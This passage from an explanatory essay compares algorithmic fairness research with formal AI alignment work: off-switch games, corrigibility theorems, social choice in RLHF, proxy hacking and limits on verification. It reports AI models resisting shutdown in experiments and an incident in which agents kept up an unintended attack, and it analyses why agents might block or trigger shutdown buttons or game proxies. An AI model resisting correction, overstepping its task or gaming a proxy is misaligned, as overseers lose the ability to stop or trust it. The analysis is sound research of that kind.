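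Narayanan also criticises the structural turn, which the legal scholar Frank Pasquale had called the "second wave of algorithmic accountability". He thinks it engaged less with technical detail than the first wave, which limited it to blunt but vital questions, such as whether to build a system at all. He suggests a third wave that would study *algorithmic bureaucracies*, meaning organisations in which people and software make decisions together. Researchers would examine how such an organisation sets its goals, turns them into policies, and decides individual cases.

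A learning program needs an objective before it starts, but officials rarely state their goals in advance. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators discover what they value by choosing between specific policies, and that they cannot usefully rank values in the abstract. If officials cannot supply an objective, developers may pick whatever is easiest to compute. Narayanan believes this happened when hospitals began to allocate organs by algorithm, a change that put total benefit ahead of other moral considerations with little public debate. He proposes that officials revise the goals while developers are building the model, when they can see what each version would do.

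Individual cases are difficult because no policy anticipates everything. Judges who overrule a risk score often do so for reasons that its designers left out, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. In one study, about 10% of judges who overrode an algorithm did better than its predictions, apparently because they had information it lacked. The other 90% did no better, so giving officials more discretion would not by itself solve the problem. Narayanan hopes for software that could explain a decision, correct a factual error and pass an unusual case to a person, but in 2025 he thought this was not close.

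Amsterdam had openly debated its goal for Smart Check and chosen a measure to match, but the threshold came from unrepresentative records, and the city had not arranged to compare the system with its caseworkers. Taking the wider view and studying the whole process might have caught both faults before the pilot. That is a judgement in hindsight, however, and Narayanan proposes a research agenda but reports no results from any organisation designed this way.

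### What formal work can still contribute

The third wave would need a lot of mathematics. Abebe, Barocas, Kleinberg and others argued in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020) that computing "can foreground long-standing social problems in a new way". Measurement is part of the reason. The reversal in Amsterdam would have been hard to see without counts of wrong flags, and Meta's correction would look like a plain success without a measure of reach.

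Formal work could also move from predicting what will happen to estimating what a decision would change. Narayanan cites *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), by Lydia Liu and others, as an overview of this field. Liu also led the lending study described earlier. He gives the example of two students who may drop out of college, one because the work is too hard and the other to found a company. Suppose both have a 60% risk of dropping out, and counselling would lower it to 30% for the struggling student and 58% for the founder. A calibrated risk score gives them equal priority. A college that wants to help should counsel the struggling student first, and if it wants to be fair, it should ask whether each group gets its share of the *benefit*. That requires evidence of what counselling does, preferably from a trial in which some students do not receive it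 at first.

Juan Carlos Perdomo has shown that under certain conditions an agency helps people more by spending money on expanding a programme than on a model that chooses its recipients better. For example, if 1,000 people are eligible for a programme, 300 of them are in severe need, and the budget pays for 400 places, a lottery would reach 120 of the 300 on average. If a prediction model uses a quarter of the budget, 300 places remain, and at least 40% of them must go to people in severe need to match the lottery. Most research on fairness and accuracy takes the number of places as fixed, so it does not make this comparison.

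Quantitative work can even support the conclusion that nobody should use a tool. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does such grave harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk tool can identify people who pose such a risk. The choices were hypothetical, and another survey might produce a different threshold. But the method addresses whether to detain someone, which equalizing error rates does not, and it gives a county a reason to detain fewer people whichever fairness metric its tool satisfies.

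## What have formal approaches to alignment proved?

Formal work on alignment, like early work on fairness, starts with choosing a property to prove. If the property concerns human values and not just the intentions of a developer or user, someone also has to decide whose values count. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, lists instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as targets that researchers have proposed.

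Many of the proofs take an *agent-theoretic approach*, which models the AI system as an agent with probabilistic beliefs and a *utility function* that gives every outcome a number. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Because the model leaves out how engineers build or train the system, a theorem about such agents can cover systems that nobody has built yet. But it applies to a real system only if that system behaves enough like the agent in the model.

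The best-known results, not all of them about agents, concern whether a machine will let people switch it off, how to combine the judgements of people who disagree, what happens when a machine optimises an imperfect measure, and whether anyone can verify the finished system. Only some, like the fairness theorems, show that several reasonable demands conflict.

### The off-switch game

A machine that pursues a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines whether the machine still has that reason when it is unsure what people want.

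In the game, the machine's goal is to benefit a human, but it does not know how valuable the action it is considering would be to her. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and she always judges correctly.

| Machine's choice | Action is good (60%) | Action is bad (40%) | Average |
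|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring does best because the human stops only the harmful actions, and the machine's own goal counts harm to her as a loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a machine that is 99% sure the action is good gains a little by deferring, which is worth 9.9, compared with 9.8 for acting.

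The result changes when the human makes mistakes. If she errs at rate e, she wrongly stops some good actions and wrongly allows some bad ones, so deferring yields

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Acting at once is still worth 2, so the machine stops deferring when e is above 40%, which is also its own chance of being wrong if it acts. When the possible gain and loss are equal, deferring is better only if the human makes fewer mistakes than the machine would. A machine that was 95% sure of its action would not defer to anyone who erred more than 5% of the time. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) models the human similarly, as rational with a fixed probability.

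Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a more favourable assumption, that the human errs mostly when little is at stake. If the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the chance that the human allows an action of a given value, π′ is how fast that chance rises with the value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. The machine does better to defer if it is unsure of the action's value and her decisions depend strongly on that value. In their example of the opposite case, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other patterns of human error.

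A designer might respond by making the machine more uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine less confident than its evidence warrants produces less value for the human, and that the loss grows when the machine has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that in their game the human can inform the machine only by pressing the switch. If the machine could learn what she wants by other means, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

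Other researchers have challenged the assumption that the machine will learn the right thing. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that a machine might not value learning, or might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) constructs a case in which the machine's reward function has a 10% chance of a sign error, and a machine with the error may ignore advice to shut down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, describe a machine told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, and study the question carefully, yet still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it isn't uncertain about the part of its goal that its programmers got wrong.

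The human may also lack information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine may then avoid being switched off even if the human is perfectly rational. Suppose a machine proposes to install some software, and the four cases below are equally likely.

| Value of installing | Human's check looks good | Human's check looks bad |
|---|---|---|
| Machine has confirmed that it is safe | +3 | +3 |
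| Machine has not confirmed this | +1 | −5 |

The human can't see what the machine has confirmed. If the machine always asks before installing software, she refuses whenever her own check looks bad, because the possible payoffs of +3 and −5 have a negative average. The overall average payoff is then 1. If the machine installs confirmed software without asking and asks about the rest, the average is 1.75. The machine could instead tell her what it has confirmed, but then she would have to trust the report.

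The off-switch result guarantees that a machine defers to the human if it has the right kind of uncertainty and the human judges well enough. The later papers identify conditions under which the guarantee fails. None of these results has the same form as the fairness theorems.

### Five demands on a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues had started from the behaviour they wanted. They call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, and they study a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent's utility function should make it meet five demands:

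- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the pressing of the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button or cause someone else to press it.
- Any other agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious approach is to give the agent one utility function for normal work and another for shutdown. Suppose that normal work has a utility of 10, that the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the shutdown button, and that the agent can prevent this, which reduces its utility by 1. If obeying a shutdown command has a utility of 3, the agent will block the button, because its expected utility is 9 if it does and 6.5 if it doesn't. If obeying has a utility of 20, the agent gains by provoking the programmers into pressing the button, perhaps by doing something dangerous. Setting the two utilities equal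 removes both incentives. Stuart Armstrong's *utility indifference* technique keeps them equal as the agent's prospects change.

Soares and colleagues show that their version of this technique has serious faults. The agent will not give up even a tiny amount of value to ensure that the machinery it builds obeys the button, because the adjustment makes up for whatever it would lose at shutdown. It also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 for heads and nothing for tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. But if the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. It therefore arranges to be shut down if the coin lands tails, which violates the requirement that it not cause the button to be pressed.

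They knew of no solution that met all five demands. They saw a tension between pursuing the normal goal and keeping other agents obedient, which may take time and effort away from that goal. They reported failed attempts but did not prove that every attempt must fail.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function makes an agent meet all five demands throughout a certain class of environments. In these environments, the agent can shut itself down for a reward of zero, or rewire its reward to more than twice the highest it could normally get, and the reward function wrongly gives positive scores to some catastrophes. This impossibility result has the same form as the fairness theorems, because the demands are reasonable separately but cannot all hold together. However, it depends heavily on its assumptions. An agent that maximises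 reward will rewire itself if doing so yields the most reward, and a reward function that favours catastrophes is already flawed.

Nayebi replaces the single reward with five utility functions in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. He weights them so that no gain on the task can justify a loss on the others. In a one-step off-switch game, the agent then always waits for the human, however often she errs. This guarantee is stronger than the original game's, but it also requires deference to people with poor judgment, such as a toddler in a self-driving car.

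He also proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, so an agent can obey every command and still do harm, or do good and still resist shutdown. To guarantee benefit too, he relies on conditions from *Human Control* (2023), under which shutting down does no harm on average and the human presses the switch whenever stopping would be better, which requires a competent and attentive person.

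### Can a useful agent leave the button alone?

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves more general theorems, which do not assume that the agent maximises expected utility. The agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed. Thornley imposes six conditions on how the agent forms preferences and plans. For example, it must think at least one step ahead, and it must not care whether it has manipulated the button, apart from the consequences. An agent that meets these conditions will try to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and try to cause the press if it prefers the outcome in which the button is pressed.

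An agent with no preference between early and late shutdown would be safe, but Thornley shows that useful agents will often have a preference. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts before shutting down, either early or late. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the shutdown time is the same. Suppose also that its preferences are *complete*, meaning that it either prefers one of any two outcomes or is exactly indifferent between them. If it is indifferent between three facts with an early shutdown and two facts with a late one, it must prefer three facts with a late shutdown to both. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each early outcome and at most one late outcome. This means it can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairs, and in the other 30 it has a reason to influence the shutdown button.

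Manipulating the button may take time and energy, which could discourage the agent. But Thornley's last theorem shows that an agent willing to give up something now for a larger gain later is also willing, in some cases, to give up something now in order to manipulate the button later. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

These theorems resemble the fairness theorems more than the off-switch result does. Each condition, such as usefulness or completeness, is reasonable on its own, but together they often rule out an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone. Anyone who claims to have built such an agent must therefore say which condition it violates.

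Thornley suggests dropping the assumption of completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can have no preference between two outcomes and still have none after one of them improves slightly. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, as well as for the uncertainty that the off-switch result depends on.

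Cullen and colleagues have tried to train such agents, as Thorstad describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). The agents collect coins on a small grid and can press a button that makes the game last longer. The training rewards them for choosing each game length equally often and for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they have. They came close to the optimum on both.

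Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. Suppose the best play collects one coin in a short game and ten in a long one. An agent that chooses each length half the time collects 5.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent always chooses the long game and collects ten. The designer wants this loss if the agent would have to block a human command to get the extra time, but the loss has no benefit if the agent would only have to recharge its battery.

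Thorstad also questions whether the theorems show that people would be unable to stop an agent heading for a catastrophe. As in the off-switch game, an urgent request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares at all about human preferences may prefer to shut down once someone asks. This does not refute Thornley's theorems, which concern what an agent does given its preferences. But the theorems support a prediction of catastrophe only if we also assume that the agent is indifferent to what people want or badly mistaken about it.

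Krakovna and Kramár reach a pessimistic conclusion from a different assumption, that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the situations the agent has met. They construct unfamiliar situations in which most of these functions favour staying on. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because current models generalise from familiar cases to similar new ones. For example, an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

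Experiments give some support to both sides. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models with clearer instructions. Unclear instructions may therefore explain much of the resistance. Nothing catastrophic was at stake in these tests, either.

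On the other side, Großmann cites an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR into a 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack was unintended but continued. This weakens the argument that a system which understands people's wishes will follow them, though it doesn't test Thornley's theorems, because nobody had asked the agents to shut down. *The Veto Variable* (2026) observes that no result yet settles whether training tends to make systems accept correction or resist it.

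### Combining the judgements of many people

The machine discussed so far serves a single human or a group that agrees. Chatbot developers instead collect judgements from many people through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of outputs, a *reward model* learns to score outputs in a way that predicts these comparisons, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce outputs with high scores. If the aim is to reflect human values, the method has to combine the views of raters who disagree.

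*Social choice theory*, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one, shows why this is hard. Suppose three raters rank three outputs:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and whichever output the developer chooses, a majority would prefer a different one.

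The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not confined to majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into a collective ranking, and asked for four conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B, not on their views of C.
- The collective ranking contains no circles.
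- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

With three or more options, no rule meets all four conditions. The fairness theorems have the same form, and in both cases a developer can avoid the impossibility by relaxing a condition.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorem to RLHF. In Mishra's example, 30%, 45% and 25% of raters hold the same three rankings. If the output with the most first places wins, the winner is B. A runoff that first eliminates C, which has the fewest, chooses A by 55% to 45%. (Mishra's text seems to swap the two winners.) Developers could therefore train different models from identical feedback, and Mishra recommends that they publish the rule they use.

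Training a reward model settles this choice without anyone voting on it. In Mishra's example, A beats B in 55% of comparisons, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 70%. Numerical scores can't reproduce this circle of preferences. If raters see each pair equally often, the usual statistical method ranks the outputs by their average share of wins, which is 42.5% for A, 60% for B and 47.5% for C. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although most raters prefer A to B, and it would score A higher if C were left out. It avoids the circle by breaking Arrow's condition that views about C should not affect the order of A and B.

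According to Großmann, Ge and colleagues (2024) showed that standard ways of turning human preferences into reward functions can violate basic consistency conditions. This result applies to particular methods and is not an impossibility theorem, so another method might do better. Großmann also cites Eckersley (2018), who used impossibility results to argue that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand.

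Mishra draws a more sweeping conclusion from a theorem by Amartya Sen, who proved that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give each of at least two people the final say over a private matter. Mishra's example, about political statements, does not produce this conflict, because the order he derives from individual rights is one rater's ranking and overrides no unanimous preference.

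Producing one requires different preferences. Suppose an assistant can tell crude jokes to Ann, to Bob or to nobody. Ann would most like nobody to hear them, but would rather hear them herself than have Bob hear them. Bob's first choice is for Ann to hear them, his second is to hear them himself, and his last is for nobody to hear them. If each decides whether they hear the jokes themselves, Ann refuses and Bob accepts, so the assistant tells them to Bob, even though both would prefer that it told them to Ann instead.

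The conflict arises only because Ann and Bob care about each other's conversations. If people cared only about their own, the developer could let each user choose a setting without going against any unanimous preference. Sen's theorem therefore does not justify Mishra's claim that any system trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. His suggestion to build models for particular groups and purposes partly avoids the problem, although members of a group may still disagree.

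### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Even when everyone agrees on the goal, a developer still has to measure it, usually with a *proxy*, something that stands in for the goal as medical costs stood in for illness in the hospital program. A gap between the proxy and the goal makes reward hacking possible. According to Großmann's summary, Skalse and colleagues (2022) proved that optimising a proxy can reduce the true reward unless strong conditions hold.

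A small example shows how strong such conditions can be. Call a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the proxy and lower the true value. A machine has three plans:

| Plan | True value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 4 | 6 |
| Z | 10 | 10 |

The proxy ranks the plans correctly, so it is unhackable if the machine must choose one of the three. If the machine can also toss a coin between X and Z, the coin toss has an average of 5 for both true value and proxy. Switching from the coin toss to Y raises the proxy to 6 but lowers the true value to 4.

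If the machine can mix its plans in any proportions, nearly every proxy has this fault. On a map where each point is a mixture of three plans, mixtures with the same true value lie on parallel straight lines, and so do mixtures with the same proxy score. If the two sets of lines run in different directions, some change of mixture raises the proxy score and lowers the true value. Leaving aside goals that the machine cannot affect, the only proxies without this fault are those that measure the true value on a different scale, like Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, and those that give every plan the same score and so cannot guide the machine.

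This result concerns how accurate a measure has to be if it must never mislead. It involves only one goal, so it is not a conflict between rival values. It depends heavily on what the machine can do, and a machine limited to X, Y and Z could use the proxy safely. The mathematics shows only that a harmful change exists, not that training will lead to it or that the harm will be large.

Großmann cites an experimental study by Gao and colleagues (2023), in which stronger optimisation of a proxy first improved performance on a more reliable measure, then reduced it. So a developer may get useful results from an imperfect proxy by stopping early, if a better measure shows when to stop.

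### Can anyone check the finished system?

Even when a developer has settled on a precise requirement, no procedure can determine for every possible system whether it meets that requirement. For any computer program P, one can build an agent that runs P in isolation and does something harmful if and only if P finishes. The agent is safe exactly when P runs forever. A general safety checker could therefore determine whether any given program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can. Großmann cites recent results of this kind for alignment, and Nayebi proves one for agents that an attacker may have modified.

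For a neural network of fixed size, the check is possible in principle but may take far too long. In a common design, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so a network with 100 units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. Großmann cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of such networks is *NP-complete*, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Testing doesn't remove the difficulty, because a finite number of tests cannot in general certify a system's behavior on an unlimited range of inputs.

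These limits are computational and don't come from conflicting values, so even a requirement that everybody accepts can be too hard to check. They are also worst-case results, so some systems can still be easy to verify. Programmers can't tell whether every possible program will finish, but they routinely write programs that do. Nayebi likewise shows that someone can check his safety conditions in a reasonable time if the check covers only a fixed number of steps. Großmann calls alignment unsolvable in his title, but he argues only that developers can't guarantee it wherever people might use a system. He accepts that they can achieve precise, limited objectives under restricted conditions.

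Researchers who pursue *guaranteed safe AI* look for proofs about restricted systems of this kind. The worst-case results need not prevent engineers from verifying a system they designed to be checkable. But a proof that a system will do no harm also needs a mathematical model of its surroundings and a precise definition of harm, and it holds only as far as both are right.

One of Großmann's examples shows how the model can fail. An AI system helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind to each other, which seems harmless given what is known at the time. Later a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction, and the same work could help someone cause harm. A proof based on the earlier model would have been logically valid, but it would have left out the pathogen. Engineers can describe the surroundings of a factory machine's controller fairly completely, but for a general-purpose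 assistant they would have to describe much of the world, including its users.

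## Why might alignment repeat the fairness field's path?

A proof about a general-purpose assistant needs a description of the people who use it and the institutions around them. Fairness researchers left out much the same things when they studied risk scores without the judges who used them. If alignment researchers have made a similar simplification, they may face the same objections, and their field may also turn towards studying institutions.

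Several writers connect the two fields, but they mostly compare problems and methods. The prediction that alignment research will pass through the same stages is an inference that goes beyond those comparisons.

### Published links between the fields

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) make the most direct link in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, where they count biased algorithms as cases of misalignment. Software that disadvantages women or minority patients fails to do what society wants from it, which they call "social value misalignment". On this view, fairness researchers have been working on one part of alignment.

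Gabriel and Ghazavi also argue that developers cannot avoid choosing values by using *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine infers what people want by observing how they behave. Someone still has to choose whose behaviour goes into the data and justify that choice, as fairness researchers had learned. The Moral Machine experiment asked millions of people how a self-driving car should choose between lives in an emergency. The answers were noisy and varied between cultures, and in poorer countries they tended to give more weight to people of higher status. A car that learned from such answers would adopt a preference that Gabriel and Ghazavi consider hard to justify. But they think the fairness literature doesn't cover everything, because systems that make their own decisions can find solutions that surprise their designers.

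Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 310 articles and listed the assumptions behind them. Several assumptions in technical papers have plausible counterparts in alignment research. The counterparts in the right-hand column below are inferences, and individual researchers may not hold all of them.

| Assumption in fairness research | Possible counterpart in alignment research |
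|---|---|
| Mathematics can express a contested idea without loss | Raters' preferences can stand for human values |
| Different notions of fairness are interchangeable | Instructions, intentions and values are interchangeable targets |
| A method that works on past data will work later | Tests before release predict behaviour after it |
| Fair components make a fair system | Aligned agents make an aligned group |

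Dolata and colleagues are just as critical of the social side of the debate. Some critics treated all technical methods as a single black box, and some legal scholars wrote as if courts without algorithms were unbiased. Critics of alignment research could repeat these mistakes too.

Two papers from largely the same team compare the fields' cultures. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, trace AI safety research to a fear of extinction and fairness research to a fear of inequality. They argue that both fields present social problems as technically solvable without examining how they defined those problems. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, emphasize the differences more. Safety researchers relied on forecasts by technical experts and hoped to prove a system beneficial in advance, while fairness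 researchers expected failures and wanted the people affected to be able to contest them. This suggests that lawyers and affected communities could enter fairness research more easily than AI safety.

### Großmann's three claims

Großmann argues more broadly against treating alignment as a property of a model. He claims that alignment is not well defined, that nobody could guarantee it in general even if it were, and that a guarantee would still not protect society.

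Großmann's first claim concerns the habit of judging alignment by results. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. It would have been aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later caused severe harm, a test based on results would relabel the system as misaligned. Such a test can explain any failure after the event, so he wants a target fixed in advance, much as negligence law judges conduct by what a person could have known. But then someone has to choose the target, and people's values conflict and change.

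He uses fairness research as evidence. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to remove gender bias from the word associations a language program had learned. They removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the link between "queen" and "female". They therefore had to judge which associations were harmful stereotypes and which were part of a word's meaning. If such a narrow task has no neutral target, aligning a system with human values is unlikely to have one.

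The second claim rests partly on the computational limits described earlier and partly on scale. A model that handles a billion requests a day and fails once in a million will fail 1,000 times a day. Großmann accepts that many uses do not require perfect behaviour, but he warns that a failure can spread if systems copy themselves or if competition rewards it.

Useful and dangerous knowledge can also be hard to separate. In one of his examples, a model building a secure chat program recognises an unknown flaw in a widely used code library and avoids the flawed function with an unusual workaround. An attentive reader could find the flaw from the workaround. The model has attacked nothing, and a developer could prevent the disclosure only by making the model worse at writing secure code.

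The third claim is closest to the sociotechnical critique of fairness, and Großmann cites Selbst and colleagues to support it. Suppose a small hacking group targets a system that runs on unfamiliar software. An assistant explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts existing code, all of which its rules permit. Together, these answers make the attack feasible, but checking each answer separately would find nothing wrong.

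These arguments show that alignment is not a complete safety policy, but not that developers should stop pursuing it. Großmann himself calls alignment an important form of risk control.

### Aligned for whom?

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that alignment is a question of governance. The paper appeared at FAccT, the fairness field's own conference.

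LaCroix starts from the *principal-agent framework* in economics, which studies what can go wrong when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent. An employee may want different things from an employer, or know things that the employer cannot check. When the agent is an AI system, misalignment can arise along three axes:

- *Objectives*: the system's formal goal differs from the real one.
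- *Information*: people cannot see or verify what the system is doing.
- *Principals*: the people who own, use or live with the system want different things.

His main example is predictive policing, but the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied also fits. Because it predicted cost instead of illness, the program was reasonably well aligned with a health system that wanted to save money but badly aligned with sick Black patients. LaCroix concludes that people should ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost".

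LaCroix calls talk of "solving" alignment a category mistake because he thinks alignment is a whole class of problems, which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. Selbst and colleagues made a similar charge about fair models, arguing that fairness belongs to a system larger than the model. Both arguments lead to institutions. LaCroix wants safety boards and regulators to control objectives, auditors to spread information, and public consultation to widen the set of people whose interests count. He presents these measures as a complement to technical work.

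He goes too far in arguing that, for sufficiently complex goals, measuring the degree of misalignment is impossible in principle. His reasoning is that anyone with a reliable measure of the gap between proxy and goal could use it to build a better proxy. But people can often detect misalignment without a perfect account of what they want. The hospital researchers had only an imperfect measure of illness, and they still used it to find the gap and train a better model.

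LaCroix's *scaling hypothesis* is more useful. It holds that alignment gets harder as a system becomes more general, as people use it in more settings, and as it affects a more varied public. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because its goal was precise and few people had conflicting interests in it. LaCroix says the hypothesis is not a theorem, but it matches the experience of fairness researchers, who can test a tool that sorts applications for one job much more easily than a general-purpose language model.

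### The abstraction traps in alignment research

Andrus and colleagues urged AI safety researchers to consider the five traps that Selbst and colleagues described. Andrus and colleagues took few examples from alignment itself, so most of the matches below between the traps and alignment are inferences from later work.

Alignment researchers who study one person and one machine risk falling into the framing trap, which is modelling too little of the system. Gabriel and Ghazavi noticed in 2021 that most technical discussion took this form. Großmann cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the written principles of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Organisations of several such agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria.

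Fairness researchers had already found that a system made of fair components can be unfair. Suppose applicants need approval from two models, and each model approves 50 of 100 people in group A and 50 of 100 in group B. Both models approve the same 50 people in group A, but only 25 people in group B get both approvals. Each model satisfies demographic parity, yet the final approval rates are 50% for group A and 25% for group B.

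This parallel is close, although Großmann concedes that none of the experiments on groups showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The criticism that the frame is too narrow is also less fair to alignment researchers than it was to the designers of risk scores, because the off-switch game includes a human who makes mistakes, while equalized odds leaves out the judge.

The portability trap, reusing a method where its assumptions fail, appears in work on safety standards. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, surveyed research on language technology and found that developers of safety methods often take their standards from existing datasets and seldom check whether criteria developed for one population suit another. A chatbot might learn from raters in a rich country to refuse detailed medical questions and send people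 to a doctor, then give the same response to people who live a day's journey from the nearest doctor.

The comparison is imperfect because Selbst and colleagues had in mind a tool made for one court and moved to another. A developer sells a general-purpose model for use almost everywhere from the start, so there may be no original setting in which its standards were right.

The formalism trap is mistaking a mathematical definition for the full meaning of a contested idea. It matches alignment most closely when the aim is to reflect human values. Many papers in the survey use preference ratings as their only evidence of what people value. Suppose 60 of 100 raters want a chatbot to answer questions about assisted dying with plain information, and 40 want it to encourage the person to talk to someone first. A reward model trained on these ratings will score the first answer higher, and a chatbot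 that maximises the score may give it every time. The minority's view then disappears from the product, and users can't tell that the raters disagreed.

The trap is less of a threat to a narrow requirement, such as shutting down on command, because people can state it precisely even if they disagree about ethics. Researchers who let a machine learn its goal from human behaviour also avoid having to write down a definition of value. Dean and colleagues observe that this lets designers avoid asking which values are at stake. The designers still have to assume that behaviour reveals values, which is doubtful when someone watches videos until 3 a.m. and regrets it.

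Aligned systems can also change the society around them, and overlooking this is the ripple effect trap. Großmann calls one version *performative target shift*, in which a system changes the values people use to judge it. Suppose 40% of users approve of an assistant that buys and cancels things without asking, and after a year with such assistants, 60% do. A developer who defines alignment by majority approval would call the same behaviour misaligned at first and aligned a year later.

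Institutions are affected too. If 5,000 residents each ask an assistant to write a well-argued objection to a building plan, a planning office that can read 200 letters a month will be overwhelmed, even if every assistant serves its user perfectly. Großmann proposes that developers and institutions deal with such problems together, since no change to a single conversation would prevent them.

The ripple effect trap fits alignment well, but the evidence is thin. Großmann presents target shift as a possibility and does not measure it. Values can also change without being corrupted, as he implies when he notes that views on gender and sexuality have changed over the decades. Andrus and colleagues complained in 2021 that AI safety research considered ripple effects only "in a narrowly formal manner". Since then, researchers including Carroll and colleagues (2024), whom Großmann cites, have studied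 goals that an AI system can influence.

The solutionism trap, building a technical tool without asking whether anyone needs it, is the hardest to match with an example from alignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, wants AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann objects that this treats alignment as something researchers could solve once, after which development could safely resume. That may be a mistake, but it is not quite solutionism, because the institute is asking people to stop building AI.

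For example, a welfare agency might have a backlog of claims because it has too few staff to decide them, and buy a well-aligned assistant to talk to claimants. The assistant could follow every instruction and tell every claimant the truth, but the backlog would remain. When a company offers any AI system as a solution, LaCroix suggests asking, "to what problem?"

### Has the turn already begun?

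Dönmez and Falenska give a rough picture of how much alignment research already concerns social questions. They began with 37,260 abstracts published between 2022 and 2025 in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. Keywords and automatic sorting reduced these to 790, of which human annotators judged 497 to be about alignment. The survey covers the 281 that dealt with text and had a sociotechnical focus. Sorted by topic, they divide as follows:

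| How the papers treat alignment | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising preferences | 75 | 27% |
| Matching values, morals or culture | 66 | 23% |
| Measuring bias and fairness | 45 | 16% |
| Enforcing safety constraints | 32 | 11% |
| Adapting to individual users | 25 | 9% |
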